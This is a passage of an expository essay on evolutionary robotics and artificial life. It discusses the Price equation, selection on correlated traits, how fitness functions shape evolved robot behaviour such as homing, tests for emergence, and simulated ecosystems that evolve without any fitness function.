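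In the earlier example, let z be 1 for a wanderer and 0 for a spinner. A wanderer's relative fitness is 0.32/0.206, or about 1.55, and a spinner's is about 0.97. The covariance is 0.028, which is the rise in the wanderers' share from 5 to 7.8 per cent. If mutation removed the habit from about 36 per cent of the wanderers' offspring, and no spinner's offspring acquired it, the last term would be −0.028 and the wanderers' share would stay at 5 per cent. Such losses were a real possibility in the arena, where an average offspring had about twenty mutations.

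Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity. It follows from the definitions of its terms, and it can't predict how a population will change without a model of how traits affect fitness and how offspring inherit them.

We also can't tell from the covariance why a trait and fitness go together. Suppose all the wanderers happen to turn right and all the spinners turn left. Turning right then has the same covariance with fitness as crossing the charger, even if the direction of turning has no effect on how long a robot lives. Okasha and Otsuka argue in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the terms of the equation have a causal meaning only if we make substantive assumptions about what causes what.

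Interventions can help separate the two cases. *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* considers a hidden factor that affects both a trait and fitness. The trait and fitness vary together, but changing the trait alone does not change fitness. For example, a single connection strength might make a robot turn right and also steer it towards the charger. Forcing the robot to turn left without disturbing its steering would show whether the direction of the turn mattered.

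Philosophers still disagree about how to interpret Price's equation causally. In *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, Glymour (2026) criticises Okasha and Otsuka for setting aside hidden common causes for simplicity. He prefers an account based on partial derivatives, which measure the effect of changing one quantity while holding the others fixed. Hidden causes are easier to handle in robots than in wild animals, because a researcher can alter one part of a controller and run the same robot again.

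### Causing a longer life or coming along with it

For traits that vary together, Lande had extended the breeder's equation in 1979, and in 1983 he and Arnold showed how to measure selection on several traits at once. For two traits, LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives the responses as

R₁ = V₁β₁ + Cβ₂

R₂ = V₂β₂ + Cβ₁.

V₁ and V₂ are the heritable variances of the two traits, and C is their genetic covariance, which measures how strongly the two traits tend to be inherited together. The selection gradients β₁ and β₂ each measure how much relative fitness changes when the corresponding trait changes and the other stays the same.

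Suppose that trait 1 is the tendency to return to the charger and trait 2 has no effect on fitness, so β₂ is zero. Let V₁ and V₂ both be 0.5, C be 0.25, and β₁ be 0.4. In one generation, the tendency to return rises by 0.2 and trait 2 rises by 0.1. Biologists call the change in trait 2 a correlated response. Even a slightly harmful trait can spread this way. If β₂ were −0.1, trait 2 would still rise by 0.05.

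In both the corridor and the arena, robots could easily inherit unrelated traits together. Crossover affected only about a tenth of the pairs, so most offspring received all their numbers from one parent, apart from mutations. A useless connection strength in a successful robot was likely to spread along with the useful ones. A single connection can also influence several behaviours, which crossover cannot separate. The equations assume traits that vary continuously and follow a normal distribution, so they only roughly describe robots that either find a charger or don't.

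Homing spread by indirect selection only in the sense that the fitness function didn't mention it. Evolutionary biologists would call the selection on homing direct, because homing itself made robots fitter. They use "indirect selection" for the effect on traits that are merely correlated with those that affect fitness.

Lande and Arnold tested their method on bugs that a storm had caught on the shore of Lake Michigan. Svensson reports that they compared survivors with victims and found strong selection for shorter wings and a larger thorax. The selection gradient, which is the change in relative fitness for an increase of one standard deviation in a trait, was −0.74 for wing length and 0.58 for thorax size. Bugs with a large thorax also tended to have long wings, so comparing thorax sizes alone would have hidden the advantage of a large thorax. Lande and Arnold separated the two effects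 by multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each trait with the other measured traits held constant but can't correct for traits that nobody measured.

When a trait does affect fitness, biologists can also break its effect into steps. Arnold (1983), in *Morphology, Performance and Fitness*, divides selection on a snake's jaw bones into the bones' effect on its ability to swallow large prey and that ability's effect on its fitness. Multiplying the two gives the selection gradient. In the robot example, crossing the charger lengthens the robot's life, and a longer life earns more points. One crossing adds 30 steps, and each step adds 0.6/150, or 0.004, to fitness. The crossing therefore adds 0.12, the difference between a wanderer's 0.32 and a spinner's 0.20.

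A trait can also affect fitness in several ways, and Arnold adds up these effects. Regular homing lengthens life by 100 steps, which adds 0.40 to fitness, but the homer spends 10 of those steps on the charger, which subtracts 0.04. The net gain is 0.36, the difference between the homer's fitness of 0.56 and the spinner's 0.20.

Arnold recommends the division because biologists can often measure an animal's performance in the laboratory when they can't measure its fitness in the wild. In the arena, the researchers set the second link themselves by having points add up over a robot's life. Whether recharging lengthened that life depended on the battery and the charger, which they also designed but left out of the formula.

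### Selection of and selection for

In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), the philosopher Elliott Sober describes this difference as one between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* a trait. There is selection of a trait if individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. There is selection for a trait only if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

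Sober illustrates the distinction with a child's toy, which *From Toys to Games* also describes. The toy contains balls of different sizes and colours and a stack of platforms with holes, the widest at the top and the narrowest at the bottom. When somebody shakes it, the smallest balls fall to the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, the toy selects green balls, but for their size. A large green ball would have stayed near the top, and a small red one would have reached the bottom.

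In the arena, there was selection for recharging because a full battery made a robot live longer. There was also selection for heading towards the light when the battery was low, because the light stood over the charger. The light had a role that colour doesn't have in Sober's toy, but only while it stayed in that corner. In any other corner, it would have led robots away from the charger. Sober similarly argues that a general claim about which of two traits natural selection will favour has to specify the environment.

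The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that such claims face a difficulty when two traits always occur together, because natural selection has no mind that could prefer one to the other. Statements about selection for a trait would then need general laws about which traits are fitter, and he argued that no such laws exist. In the arena, every trip to the charger was also a trip to the lit corner, so a record of successful trips could not show which of the two mattered. Sober replied that causal facts settle the question. The charger refilled the battery and the light did not, and putting the two in separate places would reveal that difference.

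*The natures of selection* also criticises Sober's account, arguing that he sometimes equates selection with differences in fitness and sometimes with selection for particular properties, and that no principled rule determines which features of a population count as contributors to fitness. For the robots, one could list homing, the response to the light, or the connection strengths behind both. The choice is partly a matter of convenience, but a feature that makes a robot live longer still differs from one that only accompanies longer life.

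The best robot's habit of always turning right at walls may be a feature of the second kind. The robot's body was the same on both sides, and the arena, at 40 by 45 centimetres, was almost symmetrical about the diagonal through the charger's corner, so a mirror-image controller that always turned left should have done about as well. Turning consistently in one direction may have helped the robot reach the charger, but turning right rather than left was probably an accident in some ancestor that later generations inherited along with its homing. Floreano and Mondada could have checked this by swapping the left and right connections in the evolved network, or by seeing which way the robots in their second run turned, but they report neither test.

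## What "not specified by the fitness function" means

Floreano and Mondada designed the battery and the charger that made homing useful. They kept the charger out of the fitness function, but they put a light over it and gave the robot a reading of its own charge. Whether they left homing unspecified depends on what "unspecified" means. It can mean that no term in the fitness function rewards the ability, that the researchers arranged nothing else to bring it about, or that they did not expect it.

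### Comparing formulas

*Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness* (Floreano and Urzelai, 2000) proposed a "fitness space" for comparing fitness functions along three axes.

The functional–behavioural axis separates measures of what causes a behaviour from measures of its effects. A researcher breeding a walking robot could use a functional measure, such as the rhythm of the signals that drive its legs, but would need to know beforehand what rhythm makes the robot walk. Scoring the distance covered is a behavioural measure, which leaves evolution free to work around a mechanical defect, though the highest-scoring robot may crawl instead of walking.

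On the external–internal axis, a score is internal if the robot can measure everything in it, such as its energy level or the state of its sensors. A score that includes the exact distance to an obstacle is external, because only an outside observer or a positioning device can measure that distance.

The explicit–implicit axis measures how many constraints a person imposes on which individuals reproduce. Floreano and Urzelai use the number of components in the fitness function as a rough guide. A rule that lets simulated organisms reproduce whenever their energy passes a threshold is implicit, while a function that rewards them for gathering food, avoiding predators and recognising their own kind is explicit.

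Both 1996 formulas are internal. The homing formula, V(1 − i), is more implicit than the corridor formula, V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i), because it has two components rather than three. The axes only rank functions, so we can't say how much more implicit it is.

Their place on the functional–behavioural axis is less clear. The review *Evolutionary robotics* gives wheel speed as an example of a functional measure, but Floreano and Urzelai, in a hypothetical example, count the state of a robot's motors as behavioural. They also say that a purely functional score would miss the drift caused by a worn wheel. By that test, the corridor formula's straightness factor is functional, because it would keep its full value if a robot with one worn wheel curved while both wheels turned at the same speed.

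*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) instead sorts functions by how much prior knowledge of the solution the designer has put into them.

| Class | What earns a high score | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reproducing known correct outputs for given inputs | Very high |
| Behavioural | Acting in ways the designer thinks will solve the task | High |
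| Functional incremental | A simple ability first, then harder ones as the formula changes | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | A mixture of ways of acting and partial or full success | Moderate |
| Environmental incremental | Doing the task in surroundings that become harder | Moderate |
| Competitive | Outdoing rivals in the same environment | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Completing the task by any means | Very low |

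Nelson and colleagues class both 1996 formulas as behavioural, a category that ranks near the top for the amount of prior knowledge used. They use "behavioural" for scores based on how a robot acts rather than on what it achieves, which is close to what Floreano and Urzelai call functional. The homing formula still seems oddly placed there, since Floreano and Mondada had offered it as a way to reduce the designer's influence on the robot.

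The formula contains prior knowledge about driving but none about homing. It rewards fast wheels and inactive proximity sensors, which are parts of a known way to move around without hitting things. Nelson and colleagues describe periodic homing as the robot's task, but the formula scores a different task. A single grade for prior knowledge doesn't show that a formula can specify one ability closely and another not at all.

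For contrast, the survey describes Jakobi's experiment with an eight-legged robot. The score rewarded moving forward when nothing was near, turning when a side sensor detected an object, and backing away when the bumper touched something. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the researcher had in effect "programmed in a roundabout way" a solution he already knew.

### What the researchers supplied outside the formula

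Floreano and Mondada described their method as simplifying the formula while increasing the environment's "affordances", the features an agent can exploit for its own survival. They expected the robot's interaction with its surroundings to turn a general criterion into specific constraints. Several features of the robot and its surroundings favoured homing:

- a light over the charger, and sensors to steer by it
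- a floor sensor that signalled arrival
- a battery reading, which made it possible to behave differently as the charge fell
- a battery too short for the trial, so that two thirds of a robot's potential scoring time depended on recharging
- instant recharging, without any need to dock or wait
- a charging area where staying was unprofitable.

The tests on the best robot confirm that it used some of these aids. With the lamps off, it ended up circling in the middle of the arena, probably looking for a light. In another test, it avoided or approached the charger depending on its battery reading. These tests do not show that homing needed every aid. A robot without a battery reading might have survived by following a loop that crossed the charger often enough. Floreano and Mondada describe no runs in which they withheld a sensor throughout evolution, so it is uncertain how much each one contributed.

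The researchers made homing possible and advantageous, but they did not supply the route, the battery level at which to return, or the connections that linked a low battery to steering towards the light. All of these evolved under selection.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that designers also introduce knowledge through sensors, training environments and starting conditions. They leave these out of their ranking because the fitness function contains the most explicit and varied knowledge of solutions. That may be true of many experiments, but in the homing experiment most of the help came from outside the fitness function.

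The boundary between formula and environment is also partly a matter of bookkeeping. The battery existed only in the computer, as the score did. Suppose that a is 1 while the robot has charge left and 0 afterwards, and that n is 0 on the black patch and 1 elsewhere. The robot's fitness is then

F = [sum of a × n × V(1 − i) over steps 1 to 150] / 150.

The factor a stays 1 until the robot goes more than 50 steps without crossing the patch. Every robot gets the same fitness as before, but the formula now has four components instead of two, and one of them depends on recharging. So we can't tell by counting components whether the researchers specified homing.

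This rule still differs from a reward for recharging. In both versions, recharging earns no points itself and only lets the robot go on earning them elsewhere. If the researchers had added 5 points for each visit to the charger, the bonus would have selected for moving repeatedly on and off it. Using the earlier assumption of 0.6 points per step in the open, a robot that roamed for 140 steps and made three visits would collect 84 + 15 = 99 points. A robot that alternated between three steps on the charger and three just outside it could make 25 visits. Even if it scored only 0.1 per step outside, because of the nearby walls, it would collect 125 + 7.5 = 132.5 points.

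Channon and Damper's *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence* adopts another distinction, which Packard drew in 1989, between extrinsic and intrinsic adaptation. In extrinsic adaptation, a specified fitness function governs evolution, while in intrinsic adaptation there is no such function and evolution results from how the system's many parts interact. Adaptation in both 1996 experiments was extrinsic, because a computer allotted offspring by score.

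Channon and Damper call the two kinds artificial and natural selection. They accept that both can operate in one system, but argue that artificial selection "can only select for that which it is specified to", so anything else that emerges must come from natural selection. The homing robot is a difficult case for this argument. The arena determined how long each robot lived, but lifetime affected reproduction only through the score. Artificial selection did select for homing if "specified" covers the whole scoring procedure, including the battery, but if it covers only V(1 − i), then artificial selection produced an ability that nobody had specified.

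### Trading the formula against the surroundings

Researchers have a practical reason to rely less on the fitness function and more on the environment. Channon and Damper cite Zaera, Cliff and Bruten, who tried and failed to evolve schooling in simulated fish. The three could not find a fitness function that captured schooling, and concluded that writing one can be at least as hard as designing the controller by hand.

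The two 1996 experiments changed the fitness formula and the surroundings together. Wales, Wells and Meeden varied them independently in *Nature versus Nurture in Evolutionary Computation*. They evolved controllers for a simulated Khepera robot in three labyrinths, each a single winding path. The first had only right-angled turns, the second added a dead end, and the third had bends of many angles and passages of uneven width.

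They also wrote three kinds of formula:

- The *sensory state* formula rewarded speed, straight driving and equal proximity readings on both sides, with a penalty for collisions.
- The *behavioural expression* formula dropped the equal readings and kept the rest.
- The *task achievement* formula scored only how much of the labyrinth the robot covered.

Wales and colleagues argued that a detailed formula works only in a simple training environment, while an abstract formula needs a rich environment because evolution then depends on the environment for guidance. They expected the intermediate formula to do best in a reasonably complex labyrinth. For each of the nine combinations of formula and labyrinth, they ran evolution four times, with 30 individuals over 300 generations. The best controller from each run then had four attempts to complete each labyrinth.

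Controllers that evolved under the sensory state formula seldom completed a labyrinth. Of the four that evolved in the right-angled labyrinth, only one ever succeeded. The behavioural expression formula produced good controllers only when the training labyrinth had varied bends, but those controllers performed strongly in all three labyrinths. They could even turn round in a dead end, which they had never met during evolution.

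Wales and colleagues suggest that robots in right-angled passages could turn blindly by 90 or 180 degrees, whereas varied bends forced them to keep checking their sensors as they turned. The fitness formula was the same in each case, so the difference came from the training labyrinth. This is better evidence of the environment's influence than the comparison between the corridor and the arena. Floreano's readaptation runs provide similar evidence. He kept the homing formula and moved only the light, and the robots evolved a new way of using the light.

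The simplest formula, task achievement, rewarded covering the most ground, which Wales and colleagues thought would implicitly require speed, straight driving and obstacle avoidance. Instead, many robots weaved from side to side, because the researchers measured coverage in squares half as wide as the robot and a winding path crossed more of them. Other robots stayed close to the walls and moved too slowly to finish. Controllers evolved with this formula completed the right-angled labyrinth consistently, but elsewhere they did little better than the sensory state controllers.

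The ranking is tentative because each combination had only four runs. The researchers also saw hints that the task achievement formula would do better with longer training, a larger population and a more complex labyrinth. But the weaving robots show that removing a term from the formula can remove the ability it rewarded, even when the designer believes robots still need that ability to score well.

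Sometimes an ability evolves even when the fitness function has no term for it. Floreano had expected the corridor robots to drive into something if their formula lacked the wall factor. Nelson and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Marocco and Floreano scored a larger robot with a camera only for turning its wheels forward at high and equal speeds. It learned to avoid walls within 15 generations. One possible reason is that a robot pressed against a wall can't keep its wheels turning, so collisions lower its score without a separate term, but Nelson and colleagues don't say whether this happened.

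### The robot that had to switch on a light

Floreano and Urzelai tested a stricter version of the idea with a Khepera robot in a rectangular arena. A lamp hung above a grey patch of floor at one end. The lamp was off at the start of each life and came on only when the robot drove over a black patch at the other end. The robot earned one point for every step it spent on the grey patch while the lamp was lit. Each life lasted 500 steps of 100 milliseconds, or 50 seconds. The robot's fitness was its points divided by 500.

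Robots earned no points for finding the switch, approaching the lamp, avoiding walls or driving straight. A robot that stood on the grey patch for its whole life without switching on the lamp scored zero. No robot could score a perfect 1, because the journey to the switch and back took time.

The researchers again gave the robot cues that were not in the fitness formula. They painted a black stripe on the wall above the switch and fitted the robot with a small camera that could detect it. A sensor under the robot detected the floor's colour but sent its reading only to the computer that controlled the lamp and the score, so the robot's network had to use the stripe, the light and its proximity sensors.

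The score is behavioural in Floreano and Urzelai's sense because it depends on the result of the robot's movements. They also class it as internal because sensors on the robot could measure it, even though the floor reading never reached the network. Nelson and colleagues class it as tailored and judge that it includes a moderate amount of prior knowledge. They rate it as including less prior knowledge than the homing formula, although in the light-switching task the score was zero unless the robot had used the switch.

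The experiment also compared different kinds of genome. Some fixed the strength of every connection, as in the earlier robots. Others gave each unit in the network a rule and a rate for changing its incoming connections. In those robots, the connection strengths started at random values in each life and changed ten times a second as the robot moved.

Over ten runs, the best robots with changing connections reached an average fitness of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for those with individually fixed connections. The robots with changing connections reached 0.5 in about 40 generations, while the others took more than 100.

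Their behaviour differed more than these figures suggest. One of the best robots with changing connections drove to the switch, then to the lamp, and stayed there. In ten tests from different starting positions, it averaged 0.499, or about 25 seconds under the lit lamp. A robot with fixed connections looped around the arena, only somewhat attracted to the stripe and the lamp, and averaged 0.302. Floreano and Urzelai report that disabling the camera badly reduced performance, so the robots were not simply finding the switch by random search.

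To score above zero, the robot therefore only had to cross one patch and later reach the other, which it could do by following a looping path. It did not have to look for the switch and then change its behaviour once the light came on, as the better robot did. Those abilities evolved because they brought the robot to the lamp sooner and left it more steps in which to score. They gave no survival advantage, because every life had the same length.

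Requiring an ability was not enough to produce it. In another condition of Floreano and Urzelai's experiment, the genome gave all the connections into a unit the same fixed strength, and the robots scored zero throughout evolution even though the fitness formula and arena were the same. Floreano and Urzelai stress that comparisons in their fitness space are valid only if the sensors, environment, controller and genome stay the same.

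Switching on the lamp was necessary to score at all, as was returning to the nest for Floreano's simulated foragers of 1993. The homing robot could score without homing, though its fitness function and surroundings made homing advantageous.

### A test based on surprise

The remaining meaning of "unspecified" concerns what the designer expected. In 1999, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test for when researchers may call a behaviour emergent. It has three conditions:

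1. **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in one language.
2. **Observation.** An observer who fully understands the design describes the system's overall behaviour in another language.
3. **Surprise.** The causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer.

Ronald and colleagues apply the test to Langton's ant, a simulated creature on a grid of black and white squares. It turns left on black and right on white, and reverses the colour of the square. Over tens of thousands of moves, it builds a repeating "highway" that extends indefinitely. They count the highway as emergent because it surprises even people who know the rules. They don't count a robot's wall following as emergent when it comes from combining wall seeking with obstacle avoidance, because an observer can easily predict the result.

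The obvious objection is that surprise depends on the observer, so the same behaviour can be emergent for one person and not for another. Ronald and colleagues give an example themselves. In 1987, simulated birds that followed three simple steering rules produced lifelike flocks, and researchers called this a clear case of emergence. By 1999 the technique was so common in computer graphics that Ronald and colleagues thought the flocking might no longer count as emergent, even though the birds' rules had not changed.

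They reply that people build artificial systems in order to observe them, and that a behaviour has to be new to somebody. They modelled their test on Turing's test for intelligence, which also relies on a human judge and avoids a formal definition. Because people are easily surprised, a first reaction does not decide the result. They instead ask how hard it is for the observer to connect the design with the behaviour. Ronald and Sipper (2001) kept this criterion when they restated the test in a robotics journal.

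This reply makes the test more demanding, but the result still depends on what the observer understands. The test can identify behaviour that needs an explanation, but it can't show how little the designer specified, because a person may fail to foresee the consequences of even a very detailed design.

Floreano and Urzelai cite the test in support of implicit fitness functions, arguing that robots evolved under explicit ones can hardly display unexpected abilities, but robots evolved under explicit functions have also behaved in unexpected ways. Under the explicit corridor formula, robots developed a preferred front that nobody had planned. In the labyrinth experiments, Wales and colleagues found that robots repeatedly surprised the designers of the most detailed formula by exploiting loopholes in it to get high scores with simpler, unwanted behaviour. Each loophole led to another change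 in the formula.

Homing does not clearly pass the test. An observer who knows about the battery can easily see why homing would help, but would find it harder to predict that evolution would produce it, as the failure with obstacles showed. The first condition is also hard to apply, because the researchers designed the sensors and the scoring rule but evolution set the connection strengths.

Ronald and colleagues suggest a version of the test in which researchers write down their expectations before they observe the system. The preliminary maze runs, scored by V(1 − i), would probably pass, because the researchers wanted robots that travelled and got robots that drove in circles. Homing is a weaker case, because Floreano and Mondada built the arena to find out whether homing would appear.

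## Evolution without any fitness function

Floreano and Mondada suggested reproducing the robots that lived longest. That would have removed the formula for driving, but somebody would still have had to rank the robots by lifetime and assign offspring accordingly. Other researchers have built worlds in which nobody ranks the agents. Agents make slightly altered copies of themselves when they gather enough of some resource, and die when they run out of something they need.

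Even without a fitness function, some agents leave more descendants than others, so their traits spread. A long life helps only if it leads to more offspring. Suppose one kind of agent lives for 1,000 steps and leaves a single offspring when it dies, while another lives for 200 steps and leaves two. After 1,000 steps, the long-lived agent has one living descendant and the short-lived one has 32. Food would soon limit this growth, but by then the short-lived agents would be eating most of the food.

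In the 1996 arena, a robot parked on the charger would have lived long but left few offspring, because it earned no points under the fitness formula. Without a formula, the relation between how long an agent survives and how many offspring it leaves depends on what it has to do to reproduce.

### Three rules for reproducing

Pichler's 2009 University of Hertfordshire thesis, *Natural Selection, Adaptive Evolution and Diversity in Computational Ecosystems*, compares three such rules in one simulated world. The world contains energy sources, obstacles and disc-shaped agents that move using small jets. Evolution can change an agent's size, its sensors and jets, and the network connecting them. Agents use energy to exist, move and process signals. They also lose energy in every collision, and die when they have none left.

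The rules differed in what triggered a birth:

- **Energy.** An agent reproduced automatically whenever its energy passed a threshold.
- **Lifetime.** An agent reproduced at regular intervals for as long as it lived.
- **Depot.** An agent's network decided how much energy to move into a separate reserve for offspring, and the agent reproduced when the reserve was full.

The lifetime rule is similar to Floreano and Mondada's proposal, since an agent that lives longer has more offspring. Under the depot rule, survival and reproduction conflict, because an agent can't live on the energy it has put into the reserve. An agent that put nothing into the reserve might live longest, but it would leave no descendants.

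Pichler ran evolution 100 times under each rule, until a line of descent reached its 1,500th generation. He sorted the resulting populations into seven groups by their bodies and networks. He then used entropy to measure how widely each rule's 100 runs were spread over the groups. Entropy is 0 if every run ends in the same group and about 2.8 if the runs are spread evenly over all seven. It was 1.07 under the energy rule, 1.40 under the lifetime rule and 2.04 under the depot rule.

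The agents also behaved differently under each rule. Under the energy rule, most were "drifters", which moved through the world with a single working jet and at most slowed down when they reached food. Pichler saw none that steered towards food or around obstacles. Under the lifetime rule, agents often evolved to avoid collisions, but he did not see them seek food. He regularly saw agents both seek food and avoid collisions only under the depot rule. He judged this from examples, not by watching all 300 runs.

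When long life led directly to offspring, agents evolved to avoid damage but apparently not to look for the food that kept them alive. Evidently, they drifted into enough food by chance.

*Evolving Morphological and Behavioral Diversity Without Predefined Behavior Primitives*, an earlier paper by Pichler and Cañamero on the same project, predicted that a rule based on lifetime alone would exclude strategies built on short lives. Drifters in that study lived for a comparatively short time but formed the largest populations. Pichler explains the later result in a similar way, arguing that more ways of living become viable when agents control their own investment in offspring. But the three rules also differed in other respects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the link between survival and reproduction. Under the energy rule, for example, agents could store more energy than their bodies normally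 held.

Pichler then kept the depot rule and varied the surroundings, with 50 or 100 energy sources and between 0 and 100 obstacles. Thirty runs in each of five environments showed no clear difference in the variety of strategies. Agents were as likely to evolve obstacle avoidance in a world without obstacles as in one with them, probably because they also had to avoid one another. He concludes that a rule imposed from outside the simulated world can matter much more than conditions inside it, and compares choosing that rule to choosing a fitness function.

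When Pichler put two evolved populations into one world, one always drove the other to extinction, but neither the complexity of their networks nor the sophistication of their behaviour predicted the winner. If anything, the simpler population did slightly better, though he gives no figures.

Evolution without a score can also fail to start. A genetic algorithm can always select parents, because some individuals score higher than others even when all of them perform badly. In Pichler and Cañamero's world, most random agents died without reproducing, so the program added new ones whenever fewer than 15 agents were left. In 76 of 85 runs, one of these random agents eventually founded a self-sustaining population. In the other nine, none did so within 80 hours.

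### Robots that pass on genomes when they meet

A real robot can't build a copy of itself, but it can send its genome to another robot. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, review methods that work this way. One of them, the mEDEA algorithm of Nicolas Bredeche and Jean-Marc Montanier, needs no measure of performance. Its basic cycle has four steps:

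1. Each robot carries one active genome, which controls how it moves.
2. When other robots come within range, they receive a copy of this genome and store it.
3. After a while, the robot discards its own active genome.
4. It picks one of the genomes it has received at random, alters it slightly and makes it the new active genome.

The robot keeps the same body, and only the genome controlling it is replaced. No central computer compares the genomes or selects which ones to copy.

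Although the choice in step 4 is random, some genomes spread faster than others because the robots' behaviour affects which genomes are there to choose from. If a robot has stored n genomes, each has a 1/n chance of becoming its next active genome, so a genome's expected number of copies is the sum of 1/n over all the robots that received it. If every robot stores ten genomes, the expected number is 1.5 for a genome whose robot meets 15 others and 0.5 for one whose robot meets five.

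A robot that gets stuck against a wall will therefore pass on fewer copies than one that goes where others gather. If a robot has a battery that can run out, finding energy gives it more time to meet others, just as recharging gave the arena robot more time to score. But a robot that found energy and then stayed alone would leave no copies, however long it lasted.

If an experimenter also wants the robots to do a job, each robot can measure its own performance and send its score with its genome. The receiving robots can then favour genomes with high scores. Bredeche and colleagues note that selection is usually based on such scores when there is an objective, but the genome must still reach other robots first. Suppose that robots choose genomes with a probability proportional to their scores, and that one genome does the job twice as well as its rivals but reaches only a third as many robots.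 On average, it will produce only about two thirds as many copies as each rival. If a task takes robots away from one another, doing it must therefore raise a genome's score enough to make up for the lost meetings.

### Programs, farmers and killers

*Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours* (Channon and Damper, 2000) reviewed earlier systems in which survival and reproduction replaced a score. The best known was Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. Its organisms were short computer programs that copied themselves into free memory, with occasional random mistakes. When memory filled up, the system deleted the oldest programs, but programs that had caused errors tended to be deleted sooner. A program could do little to prolong its life, so it succeeded mainly by copying itself quickly.

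Ray started with a single program he wrote by hand. Some of its descendants lost almost half of their code, including the part that did the copying, and used the copying code of neighbouring programs instead. These "parasites" reproduced nearly twice as fast. Hosts that resisted them evolved next, followed by hosts that made parasites copy the host's code.

Channon and Damper were less impressed by the abilities that evolved in Tierra than by their evolving without a fitness function. Programs in Tierra found one another's code by matching four-bit labels, and the most striking abilities were each a single mutation away from Ray's original program. Channon and Damper worked out that changing one bit turns that program into a parasite, and changing a different bit produces a host that resists parasites and exploits them. They thought this also explained why Tierra had stopped producing anything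 new.

In a simulation that Sannier and Goodman published in 1987, agents evolved an ability closer to homing. The agents gained strength by eating and lost some at every step. They reproduced when their strength rose above one level and died when it fell below another. Food grew only on two farms, which were far apart and had their summers at opposite times of year. Some agents evolved to stay on one farm, while others travelled around the world and reached each farm during its summer. Sannier and Goodman had not specified either behaviour.

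To survive, the travellers also needed the agents that stayed behind to keep the farms in use between visits, because a farm became less productive if too few agents ate there. Channon and Damper class this as partly natural selection, because the agents' strength served as a fitness value but the two ways of life came from the agents' interactions.

Channon and Damper left food and energy out of their own system, Geb. They thought that energy in PolyWorld, another simulated ecosystem, might act as an obvious implicit fitness function. Geb's organisms live on a 20-by-20 grid, with at most one organism per square. They can turn, move forward, and mate with or kill the organism in front of them. An organism dies only when another kills it or when a newborn takes its square.

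In every run, the first kind to dominate turned continually in one direction while trying to mate and kill. These organisms kept one another active, because each one's network responded to signals from its neighbours. Later, other organisms evolved inputs that picked up the same signals. They turned to face members of the dominant kind and held that direction while attacking and mating. This ability was useful only because the dominant kind had already spread. Other kinds seem to have followed, but Channon and Damper could not work out what they were doing.

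Channon and Damper maintain that nothing in Geb specified these behaviours, but they concede that the rules for how organisms develop and interact are "analogous to the fitness functions of conventional genetic algorithms". For instance, they decided that a newborn would normally appear beyond its second parent, so it was out of the way when the first parent then killed the second. A different rule might have made it a poor strategy to mate and then kill.

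### A beach between food and water

Evolved worlds have since become much larger. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents, each with its own neural network, on grids of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells. The agents need three resources:

- **Water** and **energy**, which they use up with every action.
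- **Biomass**, which makes up their bodies. An agent must collect enough extra biomass to supply its offspring before it can reproduce.

Energy grows slowly on loose biomass. The total amount of biomass never changes, and an agent that dies leaves what it was carrying in the cell where it stood. Agents also take more damage as they age, so none can live forever. An agent reproduces only when it chooses that action, and its offspring receives a copy of the parent's network with a small random change to every connection strength.

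The networks are reactive controllers with no memory, but an agent can sense its own health, its age and how much of each resource it is carrying. These readings can partly replace a memory, as the battery reading did for the homing robot. All agents can also sense the resources in their own cell, and some have a compass that gives the direction they are facing.

In the first experiment, one side of the world was sea and the other was a beach. The agents that started on land soon died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied. Some of them wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died there, so biomass gradually moved from the sea to the land. In a typical run on a 256 by 256 grid, with agents that had no compass, the loose biomass on land had nearly doubled after 50,000 steps. Too little was left in the water to support the population, and the last agent died after about 185,000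 steps.

These deaths also left plenty of biomass for any agent that could walk inland, eat and return to the sea. In a matching run with a compass, some agents began to do this after about 150,000 steps, and the population survived to the end of the run at 2 million steps. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining, and count it as having appeared when the loose biomass on land falls at least 10 per cent below its peak.

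They ran the experiment four times for each combination of world size and compass, with different random numbers each time. The table shows how many of the four runs had each outcome.

| Cells per side | Agents at start | Mining, with compass | Extinction, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinction, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
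| 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The compass made the greatest difference. On this beach, the sea always lay in the same direction, so an agent with a compass could return to it by following a fixed rule. Bejjani and colleagues do not report analysing the networks to see how miners decided when to turn back.

Mining was more reliable in larger worlds but removed a smaller share of the biomass. Biomass fell by an average of 82 per cent in the two smallest worlds where mining appeared and 14 per cent in the largest worlds. Larger worlds have wider beaches, so much of their biomass was probably too far from the water to reach. In the largest worlds, the one population that mined without a compass removed 12 per cent, almost as much as the populations with a compass.

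The other three populations without a compass at that size survived for 2 million steps without mining, but they may only have been dying out more slowly. Populations without a compass lasted longer in larger worlds: at most 90,000 steps in worlds 128 cells across, at most 185,000 in worlds 256 across, and about a million in three of the four worlds 512 across.

Bejjani and colleagues also tried four other landscapes, each 512 cells across, again with four runs with a compass and four without. On an island, populations mined in all four runs with a compass and in three without one. In a world with a lake in the middle of the land, populations mined in two runs with a compass and two without, but two of the populations with a compass and all four without one died out. The researchers suggest that an island is easier because walking straight east or west always leads to water, while no rule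 that simple works around a lake. The compass made a larger difference to mining in the other two landscapes. It raised the number of runs with mining from one to four on an isthmus, where the east-west rule also works, and from none to three in a channel, where it doesn't.

### Why larger worlds did better

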